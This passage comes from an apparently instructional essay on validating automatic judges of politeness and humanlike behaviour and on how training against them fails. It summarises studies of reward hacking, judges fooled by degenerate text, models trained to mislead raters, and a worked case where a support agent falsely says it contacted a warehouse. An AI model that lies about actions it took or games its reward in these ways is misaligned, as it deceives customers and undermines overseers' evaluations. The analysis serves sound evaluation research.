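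The judge can be a model trained on labeled examples or a language model prompted with a description of the quality. A trained judge learns any pattern in its labels, such as higher scores for longer responses. A prompted judge may interpret "polite" differently than intended, and rewording the prompt can change its scores.

### Learning from who was playing

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) built an early automatic judge of humanlike movement for the symbolic and hybrid game agents that Milani and colleagues later improved on. Asking people to judge every new version of an agent would have cost too much, so the researchers trained six classifiers on a label they already had: whether a person or an agent had produced each recording. Some received video, some a compressed image of the video or a map of the route, and some only the player's position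 at each moment.

The researchers then compared the classifiers with 60 people. Each person watched ten pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair more likely to show a human player. Six pairs showed a human player and an agent, and the other four showed the symbolic agent and the hybrid agent.

On new recordings, the classifiers correctly told people from agents between 58% and 85% of the time. In every pair that included a real person, most of the human judges had picked that person, so the classifiers' accuracy on those pairs was also their rate of agreement with the majority. When both videos showed agents, the judges usually found the hybrid agent more humanlike, but all six classifiers were poor at predicting this, and some tended to rank the recordings the opposite way.

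The training helps explain why. A classifier estimates p, the probability that a person produced a recording, and training minimizes this loss:

L = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a person and 0 for an agent. The loss for any agent's recording is lowest when p is 0. The labels contain no information about which agent people find more humanlike, and a classifier that perfectly separates people from agents gives both agents a score near 0.

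But training depends on ranking an agent's outputs. Early in training, people would recognize nearly all of them as machine-made, and if the judge scores them all 0, training can't favor the better ones. The judge needs to score a run with one sudden camera turn above a run with five.

The two most accurate classifiers received only positions, so they, like Colbert and Saeedi's method, couldn't detect a swinging camera. Devlin and colleagues advise against using any of the classifiers directly as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

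The ranking test was small, and people's own rankings were inconsistent. They chose the hybrid agent 78% of the time in one study and 62% in the other, even though the researchers had matched the videos. The classifiers may therefore rank agents somewhat better than these results suggest.

### Comparing a judge with one person and with several

Suppose the engineers give a language model their definition of politeness and ask it to rate replies from 1 to 5. To find out whether this judge's ratings can replace those of customers, they need the judge and several customers to rate the same replies. They can then check whether the judge agrees with customers about as well as customers agree with each other.

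*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behavior in chatbots, includes a simple version of this check. Six people each judged whether 30 responses broke a given rule, with two people per response, and a language model judged the same 90 responses. The model agreed with individual people (kappa 0.71) nearly as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.76, the *human ceiling*).

Many studies compare the judge with the average of several people instead, which can make it look better than it is. Suppose any two customers' ratings have a correlation of r. One customer's correlation with the average of k others is then:

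r / √(r + (1 − r)/k)

If two customers' ratings correlate at 0.25, one customer's ratings correlate at about 0.38 with the average of four others. A judge that correlates at 0.35 with that average is therefore slightly worse than a person, though it would look better if compared with 0.25. The engineers should report the judge's agreement with individuals and with the average, each next to the matching figure for a person.

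A judge can exceed the human ceiling. In this example, one that captured exactly what customers' ratings have in common, without noise, would reach 0.76. Matching one person is therefore a modest standard for a judge meant to replace a panel.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of group deliberation, used another fair comparison. For each of 40 statements rated by four people, the researchers left out one rater at a time, averaged the other three, and checked whether the model or the omitted rater was closer to that average. The model was closer in 36 of the 160 cases, the person was closer in 10, and they tied in 114. This is good evidence that the model gives typical answers. But a judge could do well on this test by giving everything a middling rating, so the engineers should also check that it ranks replies correctly.

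Automatic judges tend to do worse on more subjective qualities. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses an angle to measure how far a judge's ratings are from those of two human raters, and does the same for another person's ratings. For task quality, judges were on average 4.3 degrees further from the two raters than that person was, but on two subjective rubrics they were 9.3 and 11.0 degrees further.

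### Disputed items and unfamiliar data

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to sort remarks into Brown and Levinson's four politeness strategies. Language models made the remarks while playing Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role. Two researchers sorted 52 remarks by hand and agreed on 43, with a kappa of 0.77. On those 43, the judge matched their label 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.88.

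The test may make the judge seem more reliable than the researchers because it left out the nine remarks on which they disagreed, which were probably the hardest. The judge could match at most one researcher on each of those, so its average agreement with an individual researcher over all 52 remarks was between 75% and 84%. The researchers agreed with each other 83% of the time, so the judge was at best about as good as a second person.

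The researchers also tried the judge on 135 pieces of feedback from Zhao and Hawkins's study, and kappa fell to 0.59. The judge identified all 31 direct remarks but only 1 of the 14 off-record ones, which hint at a criticism.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to missing information. The people who labeled these replies knew what the speaker thought, but the judge was given only the words. "It was interesting" is a veiled criticism if the speaker privately gave the performance zero out of three. This explanation is plausible, and the researchers could test it by giving the judge the private ratings. Whatever the cause, the judge misses most veiled criticism in this kind of conversation when it doesn't have those ratings. At the shop, it might give full marks to "Most customers find the instructions quite clear", and training on its scores would then not discourage such remarks.

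A judge that agrees with people on a yes-or-no question may still disagree with them about degree. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested a judge of *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On 73 responses, the judge's yes-or-no verdicts had a kappa of 0.78 with the human consensus, although it missed 3 of the 9 positive cases. Its severity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the raters' average. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the five raters included Keough and three family members, and they agreed poorly with each other about severity.

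The evidence on how judges used the scale is clearer. Keough had four language models score a larger sample from 1 to 5, and fewer than 4% of each model's sycophancy scores were a 2 or a 4. The instructions described only 1, 3 and 5. If the shop's judge also rarely gave a 2 or a 4, many real improvements in politeness would not change the reward. The engineers should describe every point on the scale and check that the judge uses them all.

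### Judges that agree with each other

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used language models to judge emotional support. On 74 real conversations between people, their main judge's scores had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 with three other judges' scores. In a sample of 64, the judges' combined scores correlated at only about 0.40 with participants' own ratings. The researchers compared this with a human ceiling of about 0.45, which would make the judges nearly as good as a person.

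That conclusion is shaky. With 64 cases, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.59. The participants had not used the judges' rubric, and many of them gave the same rating. The 0.40 comes from a shortcut formula for rank correlation that assumes there are no ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of cases, and d is the difference between a case's ranks on the two measures. If every participant had given the same rating, so that all the cases shared the average rank, the formula would give 0.50, even though such ratings don't show which conversations were better. Huang and colleagues report that Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that allows for ties, is only 0.15. Tau is normally lower than ρ for the same data, but a ρ of 0.40 would usually correspond to a tau of about 0.27.

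Huang and colleagues argue that people agree too little about emotional support for their ratings to serve as a standard. They think an automatic judge can be trusted if independent judges agree with it, its findings replicate, and its scores reproduce known differences between models. In their main finding, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on a 10-point scale for holding back from advice when someone wants to be heard, a drop that barely showed in the overall average. A separate analysis of wording found that GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often. Because that analysis doesn't depend on the judges, it makes the drop in restraint much more credible, though it doesn't show whether users felt less supported.

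Agreement among judges can't settle that either, because models may share the same errors. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges agreed with each other more than three people did about how comprehensive some legal reasoning was (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). Yet each judge's correlation with the people's average score was only between 0.16 and 0.33. Noise in the human ratings may partly explain these low correlations. If 0.09 is the reliability of one person's scores, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the average of three people's scores.

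In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small, older language models scored each of 300 answers three times. They gave exactly the same score every time for 97% and 92% of the answers, but their scores had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average ratings from nine people. Unreliable human ratings can't explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between two people was 0.97.

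In Huang and colleagues' data, the variation between judges was about 15 times as large as that between repeated runs of one judge, so running the same judge again adds little. Using judges from several developers can reduce errors specific to one model, but only human ratings can reveal an error that all the judges share.

### What speech judges miss

Speech researchers use two kinds of automatic judge: models trained on listeners' ratings to predict a mean opinion score, and language models that accept audio and are prompted to rate speech. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested four of each on ten separate aspects of speech.

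The researchers created synthetic speech with deliberate errors. Some samples stressed the wrong syllable, some paused in the wrong place ("I dropped my, keys"), and one used a euphoric voice for a sentence about a dog's death. Three linguists marked each sample as correct or faulty on every aspect. The final set had 860 samples, with equal numbers of correct and faulty ones for each aspect. The researchers then measured how closely each judge's scores followed the linguists' labels, on a scale where 1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

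The score predictors were best at detecting damaged audio and unnatural speed, with one reaching 0.61 for inserted glitches and 0.55 for speed. None reliably detected wrong sounds, misplaced stress within a word or badly placed pauses. Some scores rose when they should have fallen. One model's rating of "production quality" was higher when the speaker's voice changed partway through (−0.38).

The language models' failures were different and depended on the prompt. When asked only about naturalness, with no transcript, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave scores that did not reflect wrong sounds (correlation −0.09). When the researchers added descriptions of all ten aspects but still asked for one overall score, the correlation rose to 0.40. But when they asked for ten separate scores, two of the four models gave almost everything the top mark, which made a correlation impossible to calculate.

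These errors were deliberate and probably easier to hear than ordinary ones, so the judges may do even worse on real systems. A developer who trained a voice against one of the score predictors could remove every glitch and still have a voice that stresses the wrong syllables.

When Bamgbose and colleagues kept only the 516 samples with unanimous labels, one predictor's figure for expressiveness rose from 0.42 to 0.67. The linguists' disagreements may have hidden some of the predictor's ability, or the unanimous samples may have been easier. The engineers should report one figure for all samples and another for the unanimous ones.

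### Errors that affect some groups more

A judge can agree well with customers on average and still misrepresent some of them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that politeness ratings differed significantly with raters' gender, age and education, and most clearly with age. If a judge rates replies 0.3 points higher than older customers do and 0.3 points lower than an equal number of younger customers do, its average error is zero even though it is wrong about both groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examines a possible remedy, telling the model to answer as a member of a particular group. This helps with some groups but makes the ratings worse for others.

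The engineers should therefore calculate the judge's average error separately for each group of customers, each type of message and each kind of output. They need the breakdown by output because a judge can be biased against certain kinds of output, like the speech scorer that marked down real people with foreign accents.

The judge's errors distort a comparison most when they differ between the two agents. Suppose the judge gives the trained agent 4.3 and the old agent 3.3 across 10,000 replies. On a random sample that customers also rated, it scores the trained agent 0.3 points too high and the old one 0.1 points too high. Subtracting these errors reduces the difference between the agents from 1.0 points to 0.8. The confidence interval for this difference has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which depends on how many replies the customers rated.

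### The case against language-model judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that researchers have adopted language models as judges too quickly. It challenges the common assumptions that these judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, work at a large scale and save money.

Its criticism of the evidence is convincing. Researchers mostly justify a judge by its correlation with human ratings, but the people and the judge may have answered different questions. For SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, people rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing several summaries. Studies that tested judges on the same data have used scales of 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and one study gave the judge no definition of fluency.

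The paper also cites evidence that language models replace the prompt's definition of a quality with their own and confuse separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. Superficial changes can mislead safety judges. For example, adding an apology to an unsafe text may lead a judge to classify it as harmless. This is a particular concern for the shop because an apology is also a cue of politeness.

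Using similar models to train and test a system can inflate the results. The savings from replacing human raters don't account for costs to others, such as lost income for crowdworkers.

These are strong reasons to distrust an unchecked judge, but they don't show that every judge fails. The one in *EUDAIMONIA* came close to human agreement, while the speech judges missed errors that trained listeners noticed. The phrase "neither reliable" is also too broad, because many judges give almost the same score when asked the same question twice, although rewording the question or changing the order of two answers can alter the result. The larger problem is usually validity, which depends on the quality being judged, the prompt and the people whose judgment the model replaces. The paper calls for testing judges separately for each use.

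### When a better detector is a worse judge

Automatic judges can be better than people at recognizing machines. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often automatic judges could pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were right 78% and 76% of the time, and the people who had held the conversations were right 55% of the time.

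Accuracy varies between kinds of automatic judge. In Li and colleagues' test of voice systems, nine general models judged recordings correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. A judge trained for the task reached 96%.

A more accurate automatic judge is better for testing whether a model really behaves like a person. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) uses a classifier to distinguish a model's social media replies from people's. The closer the classifier's accuracy is to 50%, the better the model has imitated them. But a judge meant to predict whether people *find* a model humanlike has to make the same mistakes they do.

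In Jones and Bergen's study, people picked the real human only 40% of the time when the model had a persona prompt. A perfect detector would therefore disagree with people on 60% of these pairs. A detector that was right 90% of the time could agree with people on at most half of them. Claude Opus 4.6 was right on only 59%, so it could agree with people on as many as 81%. But it might be misled by different conversations than people are, which only a pair-by-pair comparison would reveal.

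A detector can also miss what people notice. GPTZero recognized the 1960s chatbot ELIZA only 59% of the time, although most people spotted it easily and both language models always did. Hager and colleagues suggest that GPTZero detects the statistical patterns of modern language models, which ELIZA doesn't produce. An agent trained to avoid detection by GPTZero might lose patterns that no customer would notice but still behave in ways that customers immediately recognize as artificial.

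If the shop wants a judge of how human its agent *seems*, the engineers should therefore train and test the judge on customers' guesses about who wrote each reply, including wrong guesses.

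## Telling the quality from its appearance after training

The engineers now have an automatic judge whose scores match customers' ratings. They use it to train the next agent, and the scores go up. But they tested the judge on replies written before that training, and its scores may no longer match how customers would rate the new agent's replies.

### How a good cue stops working

Suppose the shop wants its agent to be considerate, which here means finding out what went wrong for the customer and doing something about it. Customers can't watch the agent work, so they judge it by its messages, including whether it apologizes.

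Before training, this is a reasonable cue. People who apologize for a problem often go on to fix it, and a model that learned to write from people's text may well have picked up both habits together. Say the engineers compare 100 replies from before training and 100 from after with the shop's records of what the agent did:

| | Before: considerate | Before: not considerate | After: considerate | After: not considerate |
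|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apology** | 32 | 12 | 41 | 56 |
| **No apology** | 8 | 48 | 1 | 2 |

Before training, 73% of the replies with an apology were considerate, compared with 14% of the others. After training, the figures were 42% and 33%, so an apology is almost useless for judging how the agent treated the customer.

Suppose customers rate replies with an apology 4.15 on average and other replies 2.45. The average rating rises from 3.2 to 4.1, the same improvement as in the shop's first test, but the number of considerate replies rises only from 40 to 42. The correlation between ratings and considerate help falls from 0.59 to 0.03.

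For each customer message, the model writes several replies. Some apologize, some solve the problem, and both raise the score. To solve the problem, the model must look up an order and choose the right remedy, and it can fail at either step. An apology takes four words and fits almost every message, so it raises the score more reliably. Training therefore gradually makes apologies more common, whether or not the model has helped the customer.

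*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that strong optimization tends to satisfy a reward signal instead of the real goal when the model can learn what the signal responds to and can satisfy it more easily than the goal. The paper also reports an attempt to repair an LLM judge. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric's content brought no progress, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which the judge produced its output.

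A strong correlation before training offers little protection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant cue:

| Answer | Frequency before training | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
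| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Before training, the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with quality, which would satisfy most people who checked it. Training then changes how often the model gives each answer:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(reward / λ)

Training optimizes the reward more strongly when λ is smaller. As λ decreases, the model first moves from B to A, and average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86. As λ decreases further, the model moves from A to C, and quality falls towards 0.4 while the reward keeps rising. An engineer who had checked 50 ordinary answers beforehand would have had a 36% chance of not seeing C.

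Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in a 2023 experiment with language models. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, that experiment used another, fixed reward model to measure the "true" quality, so it does not directly show how soon people's own ratings would start to fall.

After each round of training, the engineers have to validate their measure again on the agent's new replies, even if it did well on the old ones, because the earlier correlation was calculated on a mixture of replies that the agent no longer produces.

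A developer who claims only that a model appears to have a quality needs less evidence than one who claims that it has the quality. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, trained small language models to answer questions such as "Do you fear death?" in a more humanlike way, using each model's original version to score the answers. They claim that what the models express changed, and explicitly do not claim that the models feel anything.

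### When raters see only part of what happened

An agent that handles a customer's problem does much of its work where the customer can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what reinforcement learning from human feedback does in such cases.

In their model, a rater sees some evidence of what an agent did, forms a belief about what really happened, and tends to prefer whichever outcome seems more valuable under that belief. The training method takes no account of this. It treats the preference as a verdict on what happened, and so it learns to reward *apparent value*, the value that the rater expects given the evidence. Two errors follow:

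overestimation error = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation error = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues compare the agent that looks best to the rater with the agent that really is best, and define two ways in which the first can go wrong:

- **Deceptive inflation:** it looks better than the best agent would, and the rater overestimates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates it less, but it performs worse than the best agent would. It has paid a real price to make a good impression.

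Suppose a search for a lost parcel is worth 10 points to a customer of the shop. Customers believe the message "I have asked the warehouse" nine times in ten, so it looks worth 9 points on average.

| Situation | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse closed | Says it can't ask until Monday | 5 | 5 |
| Warehouse closed | Says it has asked | 0 | 9 |
| Warehouse open | Asks, and says so briefly | 10 | 9 |
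| Warehouse open | Asks, and adds five paragraphs of proof | 9.5 | 9.5 |

When the warehouse is closed, training on apparent value favors the lie, which is deceptive inflation. When the warehouse is open, the same training favors the five paragraphs, which is overjustification because they convince the customer but lose half a point for being a nuisance to read.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking agent isn't also the best one, it must show at least one of these faults. An agent's apparent value minus its true value equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The best-looking agent has a higher average apparent value than the best agent and a lower average true value, so this difference is larger for the best-looking agent. It must therefore have a larger overestimation error than the best agent, a smaller underestimation error, or both.

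The theorem assumes that the agent is trained to the optimum on unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same evidence. It doesn't estimate how large either fault will be in practice. It also doesn't require the agent to intend anything, since deceptive inflation is defined by its effect on the rater.

The gap between apparent and true value also depends on raters not knowing how the agent behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent lies about the warehouse would discount its message accordingly, and apparent and true value would be equal on average. Real raters won't manage that, but the shop could make them harder to fool by telling them how many of the agent's recent promises match the records.

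Another remedy is to build the rater's limited view into the training method. Lang and colleagues found that this can improve performance in small experiments, but it requires knowing what raters believe. In some cases, even knowing their beliefs isn't enough to infer their values from their choices.

### Rewarding a model for seeming human

Developers can train a model to be humanlike by using a Turing-type test as the reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this for *user simulators*, models that write what a particular person might say next, in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (June 2026). Developers use these simulators to test chatbots without recruiting people.

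The researchers call their method Turing-RL. A large language model, acting as the judge, reads a person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one. The person wrote one of them and the simulator wrote the other. The judge gives a score s from 1 (the real message is clearly the person's) to 7 (the simulated one is), and the reward is:

reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell, and it earns 0.50. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67. In preliminary experiments, the judge rated the simulator's messages as substantially "more human" than the ones people wrote. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking, so they added the cap. They also subtracted points from messages much longer or shorter than the real one, so that the simulator couldn't gain much through length.

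The cap limits the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it, since a message that seems slightly more human than the real one still gets a higher reward than one that seems equally human. With a cap at 4, a message that seemed equally human would have received the maximum reward.

The researchers then recruited 360 people for a test of their own. Each saw the histories of ten users and, for every user, chose which of two messages that person had written. There were two settings, conversations with a chatbot and discussions on the forum Reddit, with 600 judgments of each model in each setting. The table gives the share of judgments in which people chose the simulated message, with 95% margins:

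| Model | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate users' messages | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Also rewarded for similarity to the real message | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Also rewarded by the Turing judge | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

On chat, the Turing reward did significantly better than both alternatives. On Reddit, it beat imitation alone (p = 0.0095) but not the similarity reward. None of the people judging the outputs had supplied the reward, so the training did more than exploit one judge's quirks.

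Turing-RL scored 0.50 on Reddit, as would a simulator indistinguishable from its user. The 90% interval, roughly 0.46 to 0.54, would pass an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. But people found Reddit harder to judge than chat, taking 73 seconds per judgment compared with 51, and some may have guessed, which would also push the score toward 0.50. Wang and colleagues treat the human study as a check on broad trends, especially for Reddit.

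The 0.57 on chat is higher but not clearly better. Like GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, it means people noticed a difference, and it is a mild form of what the cap was meant to prevent. This matters for a simulator because the results of testing a chatbot on exaggerated users may not hold for real ones.

Wang and colleagues also scored how much of the real message's content the simulated one captured. The average was 4.7% for one version of the chat model. A user could have sent many different messages at that point, so a good simulator need not guess the actual one. But the low score does mean that people's choices are weak evidence of whether the simulator predicts what a user will do.

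The final evaluation used a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was given much the same question as the judge used in training. For 50 users in each setting, the researchers compared its verdicts with the majority vote of about six people. The judge identified the real message at least as accurately as people in most conditions, and the two were about equal on chat with Turing-RL. The researchers wonder whether people are less reliable judges, but that matters only if the claim is about how the simulator writes rather than how human it seems. Turing-RL was the hardest model for both people and the judge to tell from a real user.

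Other attempts at a similar reward failed outright. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained a companion chatbot using a reward based on leading language models' judgments of whether its lines sounded human. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's writing grew stranger. One passage included "you are the hero in my heart, you are the light in my eyes" and trailed off into "you, you, you." Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it human with 95% confidence and interpreted the broken ending as a sign of overwhelming emotion.

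The team then trained two judges of its own. One saw only the line in question and the other also saw the conversation. They tested both on ordinary examples and on the strange outputs that had fooled the earlier judges:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on earlier exploits | As a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line only | 91% | 91% | Severe reward hacking |
| Line and conversation | 89% | 31% | Usable |

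The first judge looks much better than the second on these tests, but in training it led the chatbot to write natural-sounding lines that ignored the logic of the conversation. Only the second judge was usable. The collection of exploits could include only tricks that an earlier chatbot had used, and training against a new judge can produce new ones.

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when training a chatbot to be empathetic. A reward model picked the better of two replies 98% of the time on test data, compared with 93% for their own judge. But when the chatbot was trained with that reward model, its replies reached the maximum length within a few training steps. The better replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer. Having the reward model compare each reply with a fixed good answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

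In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. They first checked their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, by comparing its scores with people's on 50 examples. They kept the two criteria with correlations above 0.5, similarity of meaning to the real line and completeness of information. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so they used a much smaller judge whose scores had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's.

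That chain doesn't establish that the small judge agrees with people. If people's scores correlate with Claude's at exactly 0.5, and Claude's with the small judge's at exactly 0.5, the correlation between people's scores and the small judge's could mathematically be anything from −0.5 to 1.

During training, the small judge's score for models that reasoned before answering rose to about 1.8 out of 2. But when two people compared 100 of these models' lines with the real ones, the models won no comparisons, whereas the original model had won 36.5%. The trained models wrote very long replies, repeated what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions and were too polite. Some offered several alternative lines in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped the simpler tricks but led to others.

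People easily saw through these replies, so a short human evaluation was enough to expose the failure in this case. The tricks also worked less well on Claude. A model trained without a judge, to give real human lines a higher probability, won 47% of its comparisons, or 50% when it also learned to reason first.

### When people are fooled too

Human evaluation is less useful if training also makes a model better at fooling people. Researchers can check correctness against an answer key, so they can measure separately whether answers are correct and whether they look correct to people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

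In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers trained one reading model with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

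After training, people approved the outputs of all three models more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more often correct. The researchers also measured how often people approved an output that was wrong, using questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Reward | False approvals before | False approvals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
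| Reading | General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

That is an increase of about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. The reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the raters' tests. Most raters individually made more errors on the trained models' outputs than on the originals, and raters spent as long on both, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

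Other researchers later found serious bugs in the code. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the software cut them to 482 during training, so the model couldn't have found the answers to most questions. The reward models were not given the passages. About 30% of the programming problems were also missing the end of their description. Without this information, models can do little except guess and sound convincing.

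These researchers retrained a model for the reading task with general preferences, giving both it and its reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose with the reward, to about 70%, so they failed to reproduce the original result. They had also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. When they restored the shortened passages, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training as it had in the original study, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two models.

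The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check it. That may be true of some projects, but their paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the cutting or the withheld passage.

The study therefore can't show that ordinary training on human feedback makes models misleading, or by how much. Its measurements of people are still valid. People accepted these models' wrong answers more often, and an evaluation based on approval alone would have recorded an improvement. The bugs also bring the study closer to Lang and colleagues' theorem, because a reward model that isn't given the passage can reward an argument only for how it looks. The programming result is less affected, but the cut-off descriptions may have inflated it too.

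### Tests for a trained appearance

The shop can test for this in several ways, each of which would miss some failures.

The engineers should have people who supplied none of the training data rate the final agent, and should also score it with a judge from a different developer. If the score rises by 0.9 points with the training judge but only 0.2 with the new raters and judge, most of the gain was probably specific to the training judge. This check would have revealed the problem with Gandhi and colleagues' models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats held-out human judgments as a necessary part of evaluation.

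The engineers learn less if all the scores agree, because the new raters and judges may share the errors of the old ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that new raters from the same population can share whatever distorted the original ratings, for example if the work puts all of them under the same strain. A new judge may also share the old judge's errors. If the shop's customers take an apology as proof of help, new customers will make the same mistake, however many the engineers recruit.

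**Comparisons with equal cues.** Matching can't show how much of the gain comes from apologies, because just three of the trained agent's 100 replies lack one. The engineers can instead remove the apologies from the trained agent's replies and add similar ones to the old agent's, then have new customers rate all four versions:

| | Without apology | With apology |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent** | 2.5 | 4.0 |
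| **Trained agent** | 2.6 | 4.1 |

With these invented results, the shop could have gained nearly all the benefit of training by adding a sentence to the old agent's replies. If the trained agent had scored 3.6 without apologies, it would have learned something else that customers value, though that might still be another cue, such as a warmer greeting. The test covers only the cues that somebody thought to change, and an agent can learn cues that nobody has noticed. The game agent trained to avoid visible faults such as wild camera turns would need the same kind of comparison, with the camera movement hidden or evened out.

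Giving raters more information and more time can help tell the quality from its appearance. For example, one group of customers rates the messages alone, and another rates the same messages next to the shop's records of what the agent looked up, whom it contacted and what happened to the parcel. If the old agent's average falls from 3.2 to 3.0 with the records and the trained agent's falls from 4.1 to 3.1, the gain shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.1. The other 0.8 points depended on customers not seeing the records.

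The engineers can also repeat Wen and colleagues' calculation on the part of considerateness that can be checked against the facts. They take the replies in which the agent claimed to have done something it hadn't, and compare how often customers rated such replies as considerate before and after training. A higher rate after training means the agent has become more convincing when it is wrong. Some raters should also get much more time to judge dense or technical replies, because people may notice errors in thirty minutes that they would miss in three.

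Records contain only what someone decided to log, and a persuasive argument can still mislead raters who have plenty of time. Knowing the outcome can also bias them. A customer who sees that the parcel never arrived may mark down an agent that did everything it could, so the engineers should include cases where good help failed and poor help happened to succeed.

Engineers save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, for example every 200 steps, and have people rate each copy's replies to the same messages. They plot these ratings against the reward. If the reward keeps rising after the ratings level off or fall, they can go back to an earlier copy.

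*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that during training, developers typically watch the reward and a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, but both can look normal while quality declines. It adds that developers often skip a separate evaluation or run one only at the end.

Customers should rate all the copies in one mixed session. Even then, a drop of 0.1 between copies could easily be chance, because the standard error in the shop's planning figures was 0.11 with 30 customers and 100 messages. If training makes the agent better at fooling customers, their ratings will rise along with the reward. The chart should therefore include a measure that doesn't depend on impressions, such as the share of the agent's promises that the records confirm.

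**Outputs rated above real people.** The shop's employees have answered the same messages, so the engineers can closely read the replies in which the agent outscored the employee by the most. If the agent is consistently rated more humanlike than real people, that is itself a warning, as it was for Wang and colleagues. A consistent lead in politeness may be genuine, since an agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift. The engineers have to check what in the replies raised the ratings. An apology for the weather, or three thank-yous in a two-line message, suggests that the agent has learned to exaggerate a cue.

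Ratings are noisy, so some replies will beat the employee's by luck, and different customers should rate the top replies again before anyone draws conclusions. It also helps to have two employees answer each message, to see how often one person beats another by the same margin. If an agent imitates the signs of considerateness only as well as an average employee shows them, the search will miss it, and the agent could pass every comparison with people without finding the lost parcel.

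## Testing whether the quality lasts in new situations and what it costs

If the trained agent's gain in politeness holds up in every check so far, including the comparison with the shop's records, the engineers can say that it answers ordinary customer messages more politely than before. Saying that the agent is polite is a much broader claim, because it implies that the agent will also be polite when a customer swears at it, when a dispute drags on for twenty messages, when someone writes in Portuguese, and when the pleasant answer is wrong.

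You can learn little about any of these from an average over ordinary messages. If 5% of customers are abusive, and the agent scores 2.2 with them and 4.2 with everyone else, its overall average is 0.05 × 2.2 + 0.95 × 4.2 = 4.1, the same as the engineers measured. A random sample of 100 messages would contain only about five abusive ones, and adding more raters wouldn't make up for having so few.

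### A test plan for the support agent

The engineers therefore test each situation separately:

| Situation | Test messages | What the engineers compare |
|---|---|---|
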